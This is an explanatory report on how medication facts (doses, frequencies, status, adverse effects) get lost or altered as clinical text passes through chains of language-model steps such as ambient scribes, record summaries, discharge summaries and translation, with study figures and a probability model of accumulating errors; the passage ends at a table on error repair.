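# Error propagation through multi-step LLM pipelines handling clinical information

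## How clinical text passes through several models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next and adding it to the passage so far. When someone asks the model to summarise a document, the passage includes the document and the instruction. The document's wording strongly steers the prediction towards a faithful summary, which is what the model usually produces. But the model generates a figure such as "10 mg" anew each time instead of copying it as a database would, and generation alone does not include checking the finished sentence against the original.

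Hospitals and clinics now use LLMs to write, shorten and reword the documents in patients' records. The output of one model often becomes the input of another, in a sequence called a pipeline. A dose that a doctor speaks aloud may be rewritten half a dozen times before the patient reads it.

The documents in the pipeline serve different purposes. A clinical note records what the patient reported in one encounter, what the clinician found and concluded, and what should happen next. The medication list is a running record of what the patient takes, which prescribers consult before adding or changing anything. A discharge summary describes a hospital stay and any changes in treatment for the patient's general practitioner or the next team. A handoff moves a patient from one clinician's care to another's. *Tool: Handoff*, a page of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines it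 as a standardised method for transferring information together with authority and responsibility, and lists uncertainty about the diagnosis as part of what should be transferred.

### One pipeline, step by step

The pipeline in the table is a composite. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) describes AI scribes, automated summarisation and the generation of discharge instructions as widely accessible and in many cases already in use at scale. The paper does not list translation, which the table includes as a plausible last step. A given hospital may run two of the steps and leave staff to do the rest, and a clinician may correct the text at any point. The source of a fact is its earliest record, which can be the conversation, a prescription or an original note.

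| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Does the input include the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Audio of the consultation | Transcript with speaker labels | Yes, for anything people said aloud |
| Note drafting | Transcript, sometimes with parts of the record | Visit note | Only in the form of the transcript |
| Record summary | Notes, lists, results and letters | Short overview of the patient | Yes for facts that began in a note, no for facts that began in speech |
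| Discharge summary | Notes from the hospital stay | Account of the stay and the treatment plan | As for the record summary |
| Plain-language rewriting | Discharge summary | Instructions for the patient | Usually no |
| Translation | Instructions | The same instructions in another language | Usually no |

The first two steps normally come as one product, an ambient scribe. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which speech recognition software transcribes the audio and labels the speakers, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note. Because the language model works mainly from the transcript, the quality of the transcript effectively determines the quality of the note. A wrong speaker label can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding. Doses are especially vulnerable to error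 because an audio recording doesn't show the medicine packet. In India, outpatient consultations in government hospitals last about two minutes on average, relatives often speak for the patient, and speakers switch languages within a sentence.

Some facts are never spoken during the visit. If a patient says "the same dose as before", the dose itself is only in the health record, and a model working from the transcript cannot find it. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) reports an audit of 3,000 US primary-care visits in which 32.9% of the facts missing from model-drafted notes fell into this category, while about 15% were omissions by the drafting model. The split is approximate because a language model assigned the categories, which clinical experts then curated, but it suggests that a good share of missing doses is not due to transcription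 or drafting errors.

Whether a scribe receives the patient's record therefore matters a great deal. *One note in three* (2026) examined three commercial scribes that worked without it. They produced 565 notes across 142 consultations, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. The failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates, which the record would have supplied, are excluded, so most of the notes with failures would still have had them if the scribes had received the record.

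Healthcare organisations may delete the recording of a consultation once the clinician has signed the note. NHS's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for staff who oversee personal data, says that organisations could delete the recording and the transcript after a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate. The sample wording for patients in NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. In California, UCSF Health permanently deletes its visit recordings within 30 days. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also leaves the signed note as the earliest surviving record, so nobody can later check a doubtful dose against what was said.

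The note then joins the record, where another model may summarise it. According to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026), the health-record vendor Epic has launched Ergo Visit, which summarises patient information from Epic's own record and other sources for clinicians in outpatient visits. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to adopt it. Epic also has an AI notetaker, so its software can draft a note at one visit and summarise it at the next.

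The input is larger at discharge. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model received every note from the hospital stay in date order, each with its time and type, and had to write the part of the discharge summary that narrates the stay. A model that takes existing notes as input, whether people or software wrote them, is a reader model. It has no access to the conversations on which the notes were based.

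Plain-language rewriting and translation are usually the steps that receive the least information. A model needs only the discharge summary to produce instructions for the patient, and only those instructions to translate them. If an earlier step has changed "once a week" to "once a day", the model has nothing in its input to check the dose frequency against, and an accurate translation will preserve the error.

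### The parts of a medication fact

The following source note is invented, and so is the patient. A clinician has typed it into the record:

> Methotrexate 10 mg by mouth once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. Amlodipine stopped because of ankle swelling. Rash after penicillin.

Even a short mention of a medicine can hold a good deal of structure, which researchers who build software to extract medicines from free text have had to spell out. *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance From Electronic Health Record Notes* uses 505 de-identified clinical narratives in which annotators marked every drug and linked it to its strength, form, dosage, frequency, route, duration, reason and any adverse event. That scheme leaves out status, meaning whether clinicians considered, planned, gave or stopped a treatment, or the patient refused it. The notes used in *Extracting Medication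 Changes in Clinical Narratives using Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) are labelled for this, with the type of change (start, stop, increase and so on), who initiated it, when, how likely it was, and whether the text negates it.

Structured records can store status in a separate field. For example, the prescription format published by the German Medizininformatik-Initiative has one field for status, with values such as active, on-hold and stopped, and another for the reason for that status. In prose, the same information can depend on a single word.

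| Part | Methotrexate | Amlodipine | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose and unit | 10 mg | Not stated | Not stated |
| Route | By mouth | Not stated | Not stated |
| Frequency | Once a week | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reason for treatment | Rheumatoid arthritis | Not stated | Not stated |
| Status | In use | Stopped | Taken in the past |
| Adverse effect | None recorded | Ankle swelling | Rash |

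Changing how often a patient takes methotrexate can be dangerous. Patients with inflammatory diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis must take it only once a week, whereas some cancer regimens involve daily doses, as the European Medicines Agency explains in *New measures to avoid potentially fatal dosing errors with methotrexate*. "Methotrexate once a day" is therefore normal in some patients' notes but wrong for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. If a summary omits "for rheumatoid arthritis", it loses the information needed to notice the error.

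The UK regulator's notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) lists 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020, and states that some reported overdoses were fatal. The number is small, but it covers only reported cases. The errors arose at every stage of treatment: prescribing, dispensing, transfers such as hospital admission and discharge, and communication with the patient. In the case report *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error*, a patient took 15 mg, a standard weekly dose, on five consecutive days and developed mouth inflammation and skin lesions.

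For amlodipine, a blood-pressure medicine, the critical details are its status and adverse effect. If a summary omits "stopped", the next prescriber may continue the drug. If it keeps "stopped" but omits "because of ankle swelling", someone may restart it. The swelling may then be mistaken for a new illness and treated with a second medicine. *Prescribing Cascade as a Therapeutic Error* describes this sequence as common and often unrecognised, particularly in older adults. *Reducing prescribing cascades* reports swelling in up to 30% of older patients on amlodipine's class of drugs and cites two cohort studies in which people on those drugs received more prescriptions for furosemide, a diuretic. Stopping or reducing the original medicine can be better than adding another, but a clinician needs to know that the swelling is linked to it.

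Status errors occur in scribe output. *One note in three* describes a consultation in which the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two products recorded it as delivered care. A single consultation is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

*High-Risk Penicillin Reaction Flags in the Medical Record* explains that guidelines use a patient's reaction history to classify the risk of true penicillin allergy as high or low, and that low-risk patients can receive related antibiotics, including cephalosporins, without prior testing. If a model shortens "rash after penicillin" to "penicillin allergy", the next doctor loses information needed for this choice. Even "rash" omits severity and timing, which matter because NICE's *Drug allergy*, a quality standard for the English health service, calls for specialist referral after a severe delayed skin reaction. The standard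 also requires referral and discharge letters to include an updated allergy status after a new diagnosis, and models now help to write these letters.

Details are often missing from clinical text before any model processes it. *Exploring spurious penicillin allergy prevalence in general practices in North Wales* found that fewer than half of the patient summaries recorded the nature of the reaction to penicillin, partly because the practices' software did not make the field compulsory.

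### Propagation, accumulation and amplification

Writers often say that errors in these pipelines "compound", but the word covers several processes that need separate names. Jaiswal and colleagues, for example, use it for transcription errors that reach the note.

An error propagates when later steps pass it on. Suppose the visit note wrongly lists the invented patient's methotrexate as once a day, and the record summary, the discharge summary and the translated instructions all repeat it. Only one step introduced the error, but four documents now contain it and appear to confirm one another.

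Errors accumulate when later steps add new ones. For example, the visit note may be correct, but the record summary omits the ankle swelling, the discharge summary omits the penicillin rash, and the translation changes "weekly" to "daily." The patient receives a document with three errors, although each step added only one.

Amplification makes an existing error worse or more certain. For example, a drafting model rewrites "rash after penicillin" as "possible severe penicillin allergy", and a reader model then removes "possible", which turns an unsupported suspicion into a diagnosis.

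Propagation, accumulation and amplification have to be measured differently. To measure propagation, researchers can plant a known error and look for it in the output. To measure accumulation, they must compare each output with its own input, to find what that step added, and with the source, to find the total. For amplification, they must grade how strongly each version states the error. Liu and colleagues did this with unsupported, hedged diagnoses that they planted in hospital records. They counted a claim as "carried" if the model's summary kept it as a possibility, and as "hardened" if the summary turned it into a confirmed diagnosis. The rate of carried claims varied between models, but models hardened the planted claims in at most 0.6% of cases. Propagation was much more common than amplification in this experiment, which tested diagnoses but not medicines, and only over a single reading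 step.

### Copying and handoffs before language models

Errors spread through clinical records long before language models began to write them. Electronic records made it easy to copy yesterday's note into today's, and doctors under pressure did so. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one US intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, copied text grew from 42% to 56% of the notes by resident physicians (doctors in specialist training). The researchers manually checked copied passages in 173 of the residents' notes from 2022 and found 521 errors, 61% of them omissions. Of those notes, 86% had at least one error.

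Some of the copied statements were true when first written. One note still described the team as stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, after the patient had gone back on it. Verbatim copying can therefore create an error if the patient's condition has since changed. The 86% does not measure the effect of copying, because every note in the sample contained copied text and there was no comparison group. Only these out-of-date statements became more frequent as the share of copied text rose.

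Information can also get lost when nurses hand over patients. Drach-Zahavy and Hadid (2015), in *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care*, followed 200 hospital nurse handovers and found dosage discrepancies in 23% of cases. Treatment errors were less common when the incoming nurses took an active part, for instance by asking questions face to face. A model that receives a finished summary can't ask questions about it unless the pipeline is built to allow this.

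Language models may reduce the copying of text from earlier notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted notes in a network of emergency departments. A model that drafts from the current conversation is less likely to repeat an earlier note. However, it also rewords its input, which can introduce errors that copying and pasting cannot, such as changing "once a week" to "once a day". The study did not assess factual accuracy, omissions or invented content, so it is unclear whether errors also decreased.

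## What can go wrong with a medication fact in a single step

A model can introduce an error into a medication fact in a single step. Some errors leave a visible gap, while others leave a sentence that reads normally. Each step is judged against its own input, so a model that accurately repeats an earlier error has not made a new one.

The evidence on single steps is mixed. Two of the main studies tested clinical summaries and notes written by 2023 versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. A third used rewritten exam cases, and a fourth tested what models know about drugs, without using any notes.

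### Five kinds of error

An **omission** is a relevant fact in the input that is missing from the output. A **fabrication** is a statement in the output that has no basis in the input. In a **plausible substitution**, a wrong drug, number, unit, frequency or status replaces the right one and reads as normal clinical text. A **distortion** changes the certainty, context or emphasis of a fact from the input. A **status error** is a wrong treatment status, such as a stopped drug presented as current.

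The table applies these definitions to the invented note about methotrexate, amlodipine and penicillin.

| Error | What the output contains | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about penicillin | The reaction has disappeared |
| Fabrication | "Folic acid 5 mg once a week" | Many patients on methotrexate take folic acid, but the note lists none |
| Plausible substitution | "Methotrexate 10 mg by mouth once a day" | Only the frequency is wrong |
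| Status error | "Amlodipine. Ankle swelling." | Without "stopped", the drug looks current |
| Distortion | "Amlodipine stopped. Some ankle swelling." | The swelling is no longer the reason for stopping |

Status errors overlap with the other kinds because the term describes which part of the fact is wrong, not how it went wrong. In the table's amlodipine example, the model dropped a word, which is an omission. The effect on the reader is closer to that of a substitution, because the medication list looks complete but contains one drug too many.

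Omissions can also turn into false statements. If a summary leaves out the penicillin rash, a careful reader may notice the missing allergy information and look for it, but they have no reason to look if the summary says "no known drug allergies". Wael Salloum, a co-founder of a clinical AI firm, told MDedge that this had happened with patients who did have drug allergies. His account is an anecdote with no count, but the error is easy to explain because many note templates have an allergy line to fill in.

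Researchers mostly use the word "hallucination", but they define it differently. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any sentence in a note that the consultation transcript does not support. It divides hallucinations into fabrications, negations (the output denies a clinically relevant fact), unsupported claims about causes, and contextual errors that mix unrelated topics. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) calls an error a hallucination only if the correct value is absent from the original text, and an inaccuracy if the correct value is there but the model got it wrong. Changing methotrexate from weekly to daily is therefore a hallucination under the first definition and an inaccuracy under the second.

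### Inferences and other borderline cases

Suppose a summary of the invented note says "amlodipine, previously taken for high blood pressure". The note gives no reason for the drug. High blood pressure is a good guess, but doctors also prescribe amlodipine for angina. The added reason is a fabrication by the strict definition, and counting it as one makes practical sense because the next reader cannot tell the guess from something a clinician documented.

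One objection to counting every inference as an error is that it treats harmless inferences like dangerous ones. A sensible test is whether the inference follows from the input alone. "Once a week" is enough to infer "every seven days", but "10 mg" is not enough to infer "four 2.5 mg tablets", even though the arithmetic is right, because methotrexate tablets come in more than one strength. A patient with 10 mg tablets who takes four gets four times the intended dose.

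Causes are harder to judge. Asgari and colleagues tested one prompt that forbids the model from relating causes to medical conditions unless the physician has explicitly done so. This blocks invented explanations. But if a patient says that their ankles swelled after they started amlodipine and the doctor replies "let's stop it", the doctor hasn't explicitly stated the link. A model that follows the prompt strictly might leave out that link, which is the most useful part of the exchange.

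Vagueness is also hard to classify, for instance when "rash after penicillin" becomes "penicillin sensitivity". According to Clinical Trials Arena, a study of medical summaries written by GPT-4o and Llama-3 counted both overly general and incorrect statements as hallucinations. "Distortion" fits vague statements better, since the model invented nothing.

Every summary leaves things out, and whether an omission is an error depends on the document's purpose and reader. A prescriber needs to know why amlodipine was stopped, while a physiotherapist may only need to know about the ankle swelling. In the study by Williams and colleagues, pairs of emergency doctors initially agreed on 95.8% of judgements about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions, which required them to decide what was relevant.

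### Why wrong values tend to look right

The model usually keeps a value that the input states clearly. When the value is missing, vague or contradictory, the model tends to fill in what similar documents in its training data normally contain. The resulting error looks like correct text because the same patterns produce both, whereas a random corruption such as "methotrexate 10 kg" would be obvious at once.

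Most tablets are taken daily, so "once a day" often follows a drug name and dose in text. Models would therefore probably change a weekly methotrexate dose to a daily one more often than the reverse, though the single-step studies do not test this.

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) measured gap-filling directly in *Same Illness, Different Voice*. They took 1,000 patient cases from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had a Gemini model retell each one as a clinician, as a patient preoccupied with money and work, and as a patient who spoke in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then rewrote the retellings as clinical vignettes, with instructions to keep every number and add nothing.

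The models still added details that were not in the narrative. They added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose in 29% of rewrites from the financial-strain voice, 19% from the cultural voice and 8% from the clinical voice. They added a numerical age in 34% of rewrites from the two patient voices, with a median error of eight years. They also commonly added phrases like "no known drug allergies".

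The difference between voices fits the gap-filling explanation. A clinical vignette normally opens with an age and contains measurements, but patients often don't supply these details. A competing explanation is that the models remembered the original exam questions. Singh and colleagues found that 12% of the invented values matched the original case, so memory may explain some of them, but not the great majority.

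These percentages combine doses with vital signs and laboratory values, so they are not rates of wrong doses. A single LLM judge did the counting, and no clinician checked its work. The share of patient-voice rewrites containing inventions ranged from 5% for one model to 39% for another, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. The study did not include the strongest commercial models.

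Replacing free prose with a rigid form to prevent fabrication can increase omission. The same models retained only 72% to 73% of the facts when they extracted the patients' accounts into fixed fields, compared with 81% to 84% when they rewrote the accounts as prose. The form lacked a dedicated field for some facts, such as remedies the patient had taken. These results come from one particular form and prompt.

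Models behave similarly with real clinical notes. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 emergency department notes with passages blanked out to protect privacy. Reviewers classified 48 hallucinations in its summaries, and the largest group, 15, was text the model made up to fill the blanks. In the most serious case, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Another 24 hallucinations were follow-up appointments, follow-up instructions or advice on when to return, all standard contents of a discharge summary.

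Three more were medication plans in which the summaries told patients to continue their medicines as prescribed, although the notes had no such instruction. A patient who has just had a bad reaction to a drug could read this routine-looking sentence as an instruction to keep taking the drug.

The blanks were an artefact of the research data, so the study probably overstates how often GPT-4 would have invented text from complete notes. But gaps also occur in ordinary use. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used at three Taiwanese hospitals. Its prompts instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to use only the supplied data and introduce no new values, but the model reported an average body temperature that was not in the record. The hospitals stopped using the tool for vital signs.

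### Why adverse effects may be especially exposed

An adverse effect links a drug to something that happened to the patient. A rewrite can lose that link by dropping the word "because", even if it keeps "amlodipine", "stopped" and "ankle swelling". Adverse effects also often concern drugs that the patient no longer takes, so a summary of current treatment can easily omit them.

Output formats can make this worse. In several experiments, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to list each medicine with its dose, frequency and indication, and to document whether the patient had drug allergies. Ankle swelling from amlodipine fits neither instruction because it is a side effect, not an allergy. The list also has no place to record that a medicine was stopped. A model can still mention both facts elsewhere in the note, but the format doesn't prompt it to.

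Training data may also be a source of weakness. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared how often general text mentions what a drug treats with how often it mentions who must not take it (its contraindications). For example, the muscle disease myasthenia gravis is a contraindication for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. For each of 574 drugs, they sampled three treated conditions and three contraindications from a database and searched for them in the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 research abstracts.

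The two sources together named 29.0% of the treated conditions and 15.9% of the contraindications. Famous drugs have longer articles, so the analysis compared each drug only with itself and pooled the results. The odds that the text named a treated condition were 2.19 times the odds that it named a contraindication. Official US drug labels showed no such gap.

Language models had a similar imbalance. Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing would score 20%. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on treated conditions rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size. Nobody traced the facts through the models' training data, so the link between the text and the models' knowledge is a correlation.

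LABEL tests drug knowledge rather than summarisation, and it covers contraindications but not adverse effects. Adding a passage that named the right condition raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points for contraindications and 11.1 for treated conditions, which counts against the worry. A summarising model normally receives the relevant note as input, so it should be able to use a clearly written "stopped because of ankle swelling" about as well as a clearly written reason for treatment.

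The risk is greater when the input is vague. When a passage named only a broad family of diseases, the models often chose a wrong but closely related disease from that family. Phrases like "reaction to penicillin" or "didn't get on with amlodipine" leave room for the same kind of plausible guess. These studies don't measure whether models lose or alter adverse effects more often than doses. Asgari and colleagues and Williams and colleagues both sort errors by broad section of the note, without a separate category for adverse effects.

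### How often single steps go wrong

Asgari and colleagues carried out one of the largest manual checks of model-written notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock primary-care visits, and changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

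Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the doctors marked 1,712 (3.45%) as relevant content that the note left out. Omissions were more common, but hallucinations were more often "major" (44% compared with 16.7%), meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

The major hallucinations occurred most often in the plan, the section of a note that records new prescriptions. Of the major omissions, 35% concerned the patient's background, a category that combines past illnesses, medicines, allergies, and family and social history, with no separate figure for medicines.

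The researchers also graded major errors with a scheme from medical-device regulation that combines likelihood with consequence. The consequence scale runs from minor upset to the death of several patients. Daily methotrexate would rank high on consequence because it can kill. But the researchers based likelihood on how often an error appeared in the test notes, and 25 notes are too few to measure rare errors reliably. An error that affects one note in 100 has a 78% chance of not appearing in a sample that size.

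Results also varied widely between workflows around the 1.47% average. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. This produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 in an experiment where a structured prompt produced the note directly. The two-step experiment produced 54 hallucinations of either severity, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. The extra step created another opportunity for error, at least with this model and prompt.

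A later version of the prompt asked for all important negative findings, told the model to preserve quantities, and let it write "unknown" for the status of a problem. It did considerably better, with one major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. Several instructions had changed at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the improvement. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells an ambient scribe and had used the baseline prompts in its own product.

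Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 turn the doctor's note from each visit into a discharge summary. They instructed both models to use only information from the note. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed every summary.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
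|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

Between the two models, inaccuracies fell sharply while omissions barely changed. This may be partly because GPT-4's summaries were about a third shorter. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the individual errors are still instructive. One summary recorded acetaminophen (paracetamol) as given when it had only been ordered, which is a status error. Another omitted concern about an overdose of the same drug.

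Most errors were minor. An emergency physician rated the potential harm of GPT-4's errors at an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. The average was highest for inaccuracies (0.70) and lowest for hallucinations (0.42). This may be because replacing a correct value does more harm than adding a routine phrase, but there were only 10 inaccuracies, so the difference could easily be chance.

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a more recent study, by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, of Epic IP Insights, a commercial tool that works inside the hospital record. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 encounters in a seven-hospital health system and built an automated detector that split each summary into small factual units and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations.

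That is about seven flagged units per summary, which would be alarming if the detector is right. In a check of five summaries with 295 units, it agreed with physicians 96.95% of the time. If the remaining 3% were all errors in the same direction, the true rate could be between about 9% and 15%, and five summaries are too few to rule out a larger discrepancy. The published figures also do not show how many flagged units concerned medicines.

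The same study found that the tool used on average only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital records are repetitive and a short summary need not draw on every note, so Yesil Science goes too far in calling this "cherry-picking". But if the only mention of a penicillin rash is in a note the tool didn't use, the summary can't draw on that mention. When users generated a summary again, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so a user who checks one version learns little about the next.

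Physicians who used another recent system reported made-up content far less often. In a study by Grolleau and colleagues, described by epocrates (2026), physicians assessed 100 summaries of hospital stays and reported missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in 2%. According to Hughes, the setting was a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used a workflow built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The workflow has several steps, so these are not strictly single-step rates. The physicians were also treating patients at the time and may have missed errors that a dedicated reviewer would have found.

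### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Published hallucination rates in medical summarisation range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist from 2026. Much of that range comes from differences in how studies count errors. Suppose a model changes "once a week" to "once a day" in the invented note and gets everything else right. The error rate is 33% if we count the note's three sentences, 14% if we count its seven details about the medicines (a dose, a route, a frequency, a reason, a status and two adverse effects), and 100% if we count notes that contain an error.

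Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, and Williams and colleagues found them in 42% of summaries. The gap looks large because the two rates use different units. Counted per document, the rates are almost the same, at 0.42 hallucinations per note in the first study (191 in 450) and 0.48 per summary in the second (48 in 100).

| Study | What the percentage counts | Hallucination rate | Average per document |
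|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in the note | 1.47% | 0.42 |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | Summaries with at least one | 42% | 0.48 |
| Bodanki and colleagues, as reported by Yesil Science | Small factual units | 11.79% | 7.1 |

Even the last column is only a rough guide, because the documents differ in length and the definitions of hallucination differ. The first row is also a count of affected sentences, while the second is a count of individual errors. If Williams and colleagues had used the broader definition, their 10 inaccuracies would have counted as hallucinations too, and the average would have been 0.58. But 15 of their hallucinations filled blanks that a real note would not have had.

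The 3.45% omission rate is a share of everything people said in the consultation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain, so more small talk would lower the rate without improving the note. Each document had an average of 3.8 omitted sentences, of which 0.6 were major.

The measured error rate also depends on which judge is used. Singh and colleagues had three LLM judges check the same set of clinical-voice retellings for added details that could affect diagnosis or management. The judges flagged 23%, 38% and 61% of the retellings. An automated rate is hard to interpret unless clinicians have checked a good-sized sample of the judge's decisions.

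Comparisons with human performance can go wrong for the same reasons. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts produced fewer errors than human note-takers, partly by citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But different people counted the errors in that study, using different rules. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from transcripts, and reviewers checked these in the same way as the model's notes. This comparison is more informative and less favorable to the model. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

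The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* did not pool results from its 21 sources because their definitions, settings and outcome measures varied too much. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk et al., 2026) calls for consistent error categories. For medicines, a useful start would be to report errors separately for dose, frequency, status and adverse effect, each as a share of the times the input states that detail. A 1% error rate for frequency would then mean that one in 100 frequencies stated in the input came out wrong, and a hospital could judge whether that was acceptable for methotrexate.

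## Why errors accumulate and become harder to detect

A pipeline can produce faulty documents quite often even if each model in it is very accurate. This follows from probability theory and applies to clinical text as much as to any other. The experiments testing it were mostly done outside medicine, with one pipeline that wrote financial reports and another that explained public topics such as photosynthesis. The clinical tests used a simulated health record and synthetic triage cases.

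### Small losses multiply

Suppose that step k of a pipeline leaves a medication fact intact with probability sₖ. If the steps fail independently and no later step repairs the damage, the probability that the fact survives all n steps is

> s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If each of four steps preserves a fact correctly 99.9% of the time, a single fact is still correct at the end 99.6% of the time. A medication list contains many facts, so it is more likely to contain an error. If a patient takes 12 medicines and the list gives five parts for each (say dose, unit, route, frequency and status), it has 60 parts. Four steps create 240 opportunities for error, and the probability that the whole list is still correct is 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 79%. About one such patient in five gets a list with at least one error.

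The number of facts matters as much as the number of steps. A patient with four medicines has only 80 opportunities for error and a 92% chance of a correct list. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to show that a task with 69 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds less than half the time. Clinical pipelines have far fewer steps, but a long medication list adds opportunities for error at each one. For 95% of the 12-medicine lists to be fully correct, each step could damage only about one part in 4,700.

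### When errors are not independent

Real steps don't fail independently, so multiplying their success rates can give the wrong probability that all of them succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

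When errors are rare, the formula is safer than the coin example suggests. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits on a chain's reliability that hold under any kind of dependence between stages. The reliability is at most that of the weakest stage and at least one minus the sum of the stages' error probabilities. For the 240 opportunities in the medication list, these limits are 99.9% and 76%, so the formula's 79% is close to the worst case.

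Dependence between errors doesn't change the average number of new errors, which stays at 0.24 per list. If errors came in groups of four, 6% of lists would contain four errors each and the rest would contain none. A hospital that counted only affected lists would see an improvement, even though patients as a group would face as many errors as before.

Errors cluster because some records are contradictory or badly written, which makes them hard to process at every step. They also cluster when software cuts long inputs to fit a size limit. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that when fields always appear in the same order and the software keeps only the beginning, a field's position alone determines whether it survives. If allergies were listed last, the penicillin rash would be lost from every record above the limit, and an average survival rate would hide this.

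One error may also make the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes after seeing mistakes in their own earlier turns, and larger models were no less prone to this. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when the model reasons before answering. These experiments followed one model through a long task. In a clinical pipeline, each step normally starts afresh from the previous step's document, so a wrong dose in that document may not make further errors more likely in the same way.

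Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so using models from different vendors does not make their errors independent. Neither study tested models on carrying facts over from a document, where the right answer is in the input.

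If two copies of a model write successive documents and make errors on the same records, they introduce errors into fewer documents than two unrelated models would. But if one copy checks the other's work, it tends to miss the errors the other made.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example in which three GPT-4 judges, each with a 15% error rate, check a discharge summary. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one judge errs is 39%. The review states that correlation raises this figure, but its own formula gives a lower one, about 19% at a correlation of 0.6. If the judges decide by majority vote, correlation raises the majority's error rate from 6% to 11%, which is not much better than the 15% for a single judge. The value of 0.6 is a rough assumption, because it is based on how often models agreed when both were wrong (60%), which is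 not a correlation coefficient.

### Adding repair

Later steps can also correct errors. The simplest way to model this is to treat each fact as either right or wrong. At every step, a right fact becomes wrong with probability e, and a wrong fact becomes right with probability r. If a share w of the facts is wrong before a step, the share afterwards is

> w(1 − r) + (1 − w)e

The first term is the old errors that remain, and the second is the new ones. Starting from a source without errors, the wrong share after n steps is

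> e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ)

The table uses an error rate of 2% per step, chosen for illustration.

| Steps | No repair | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 21.9% | 6.2% |

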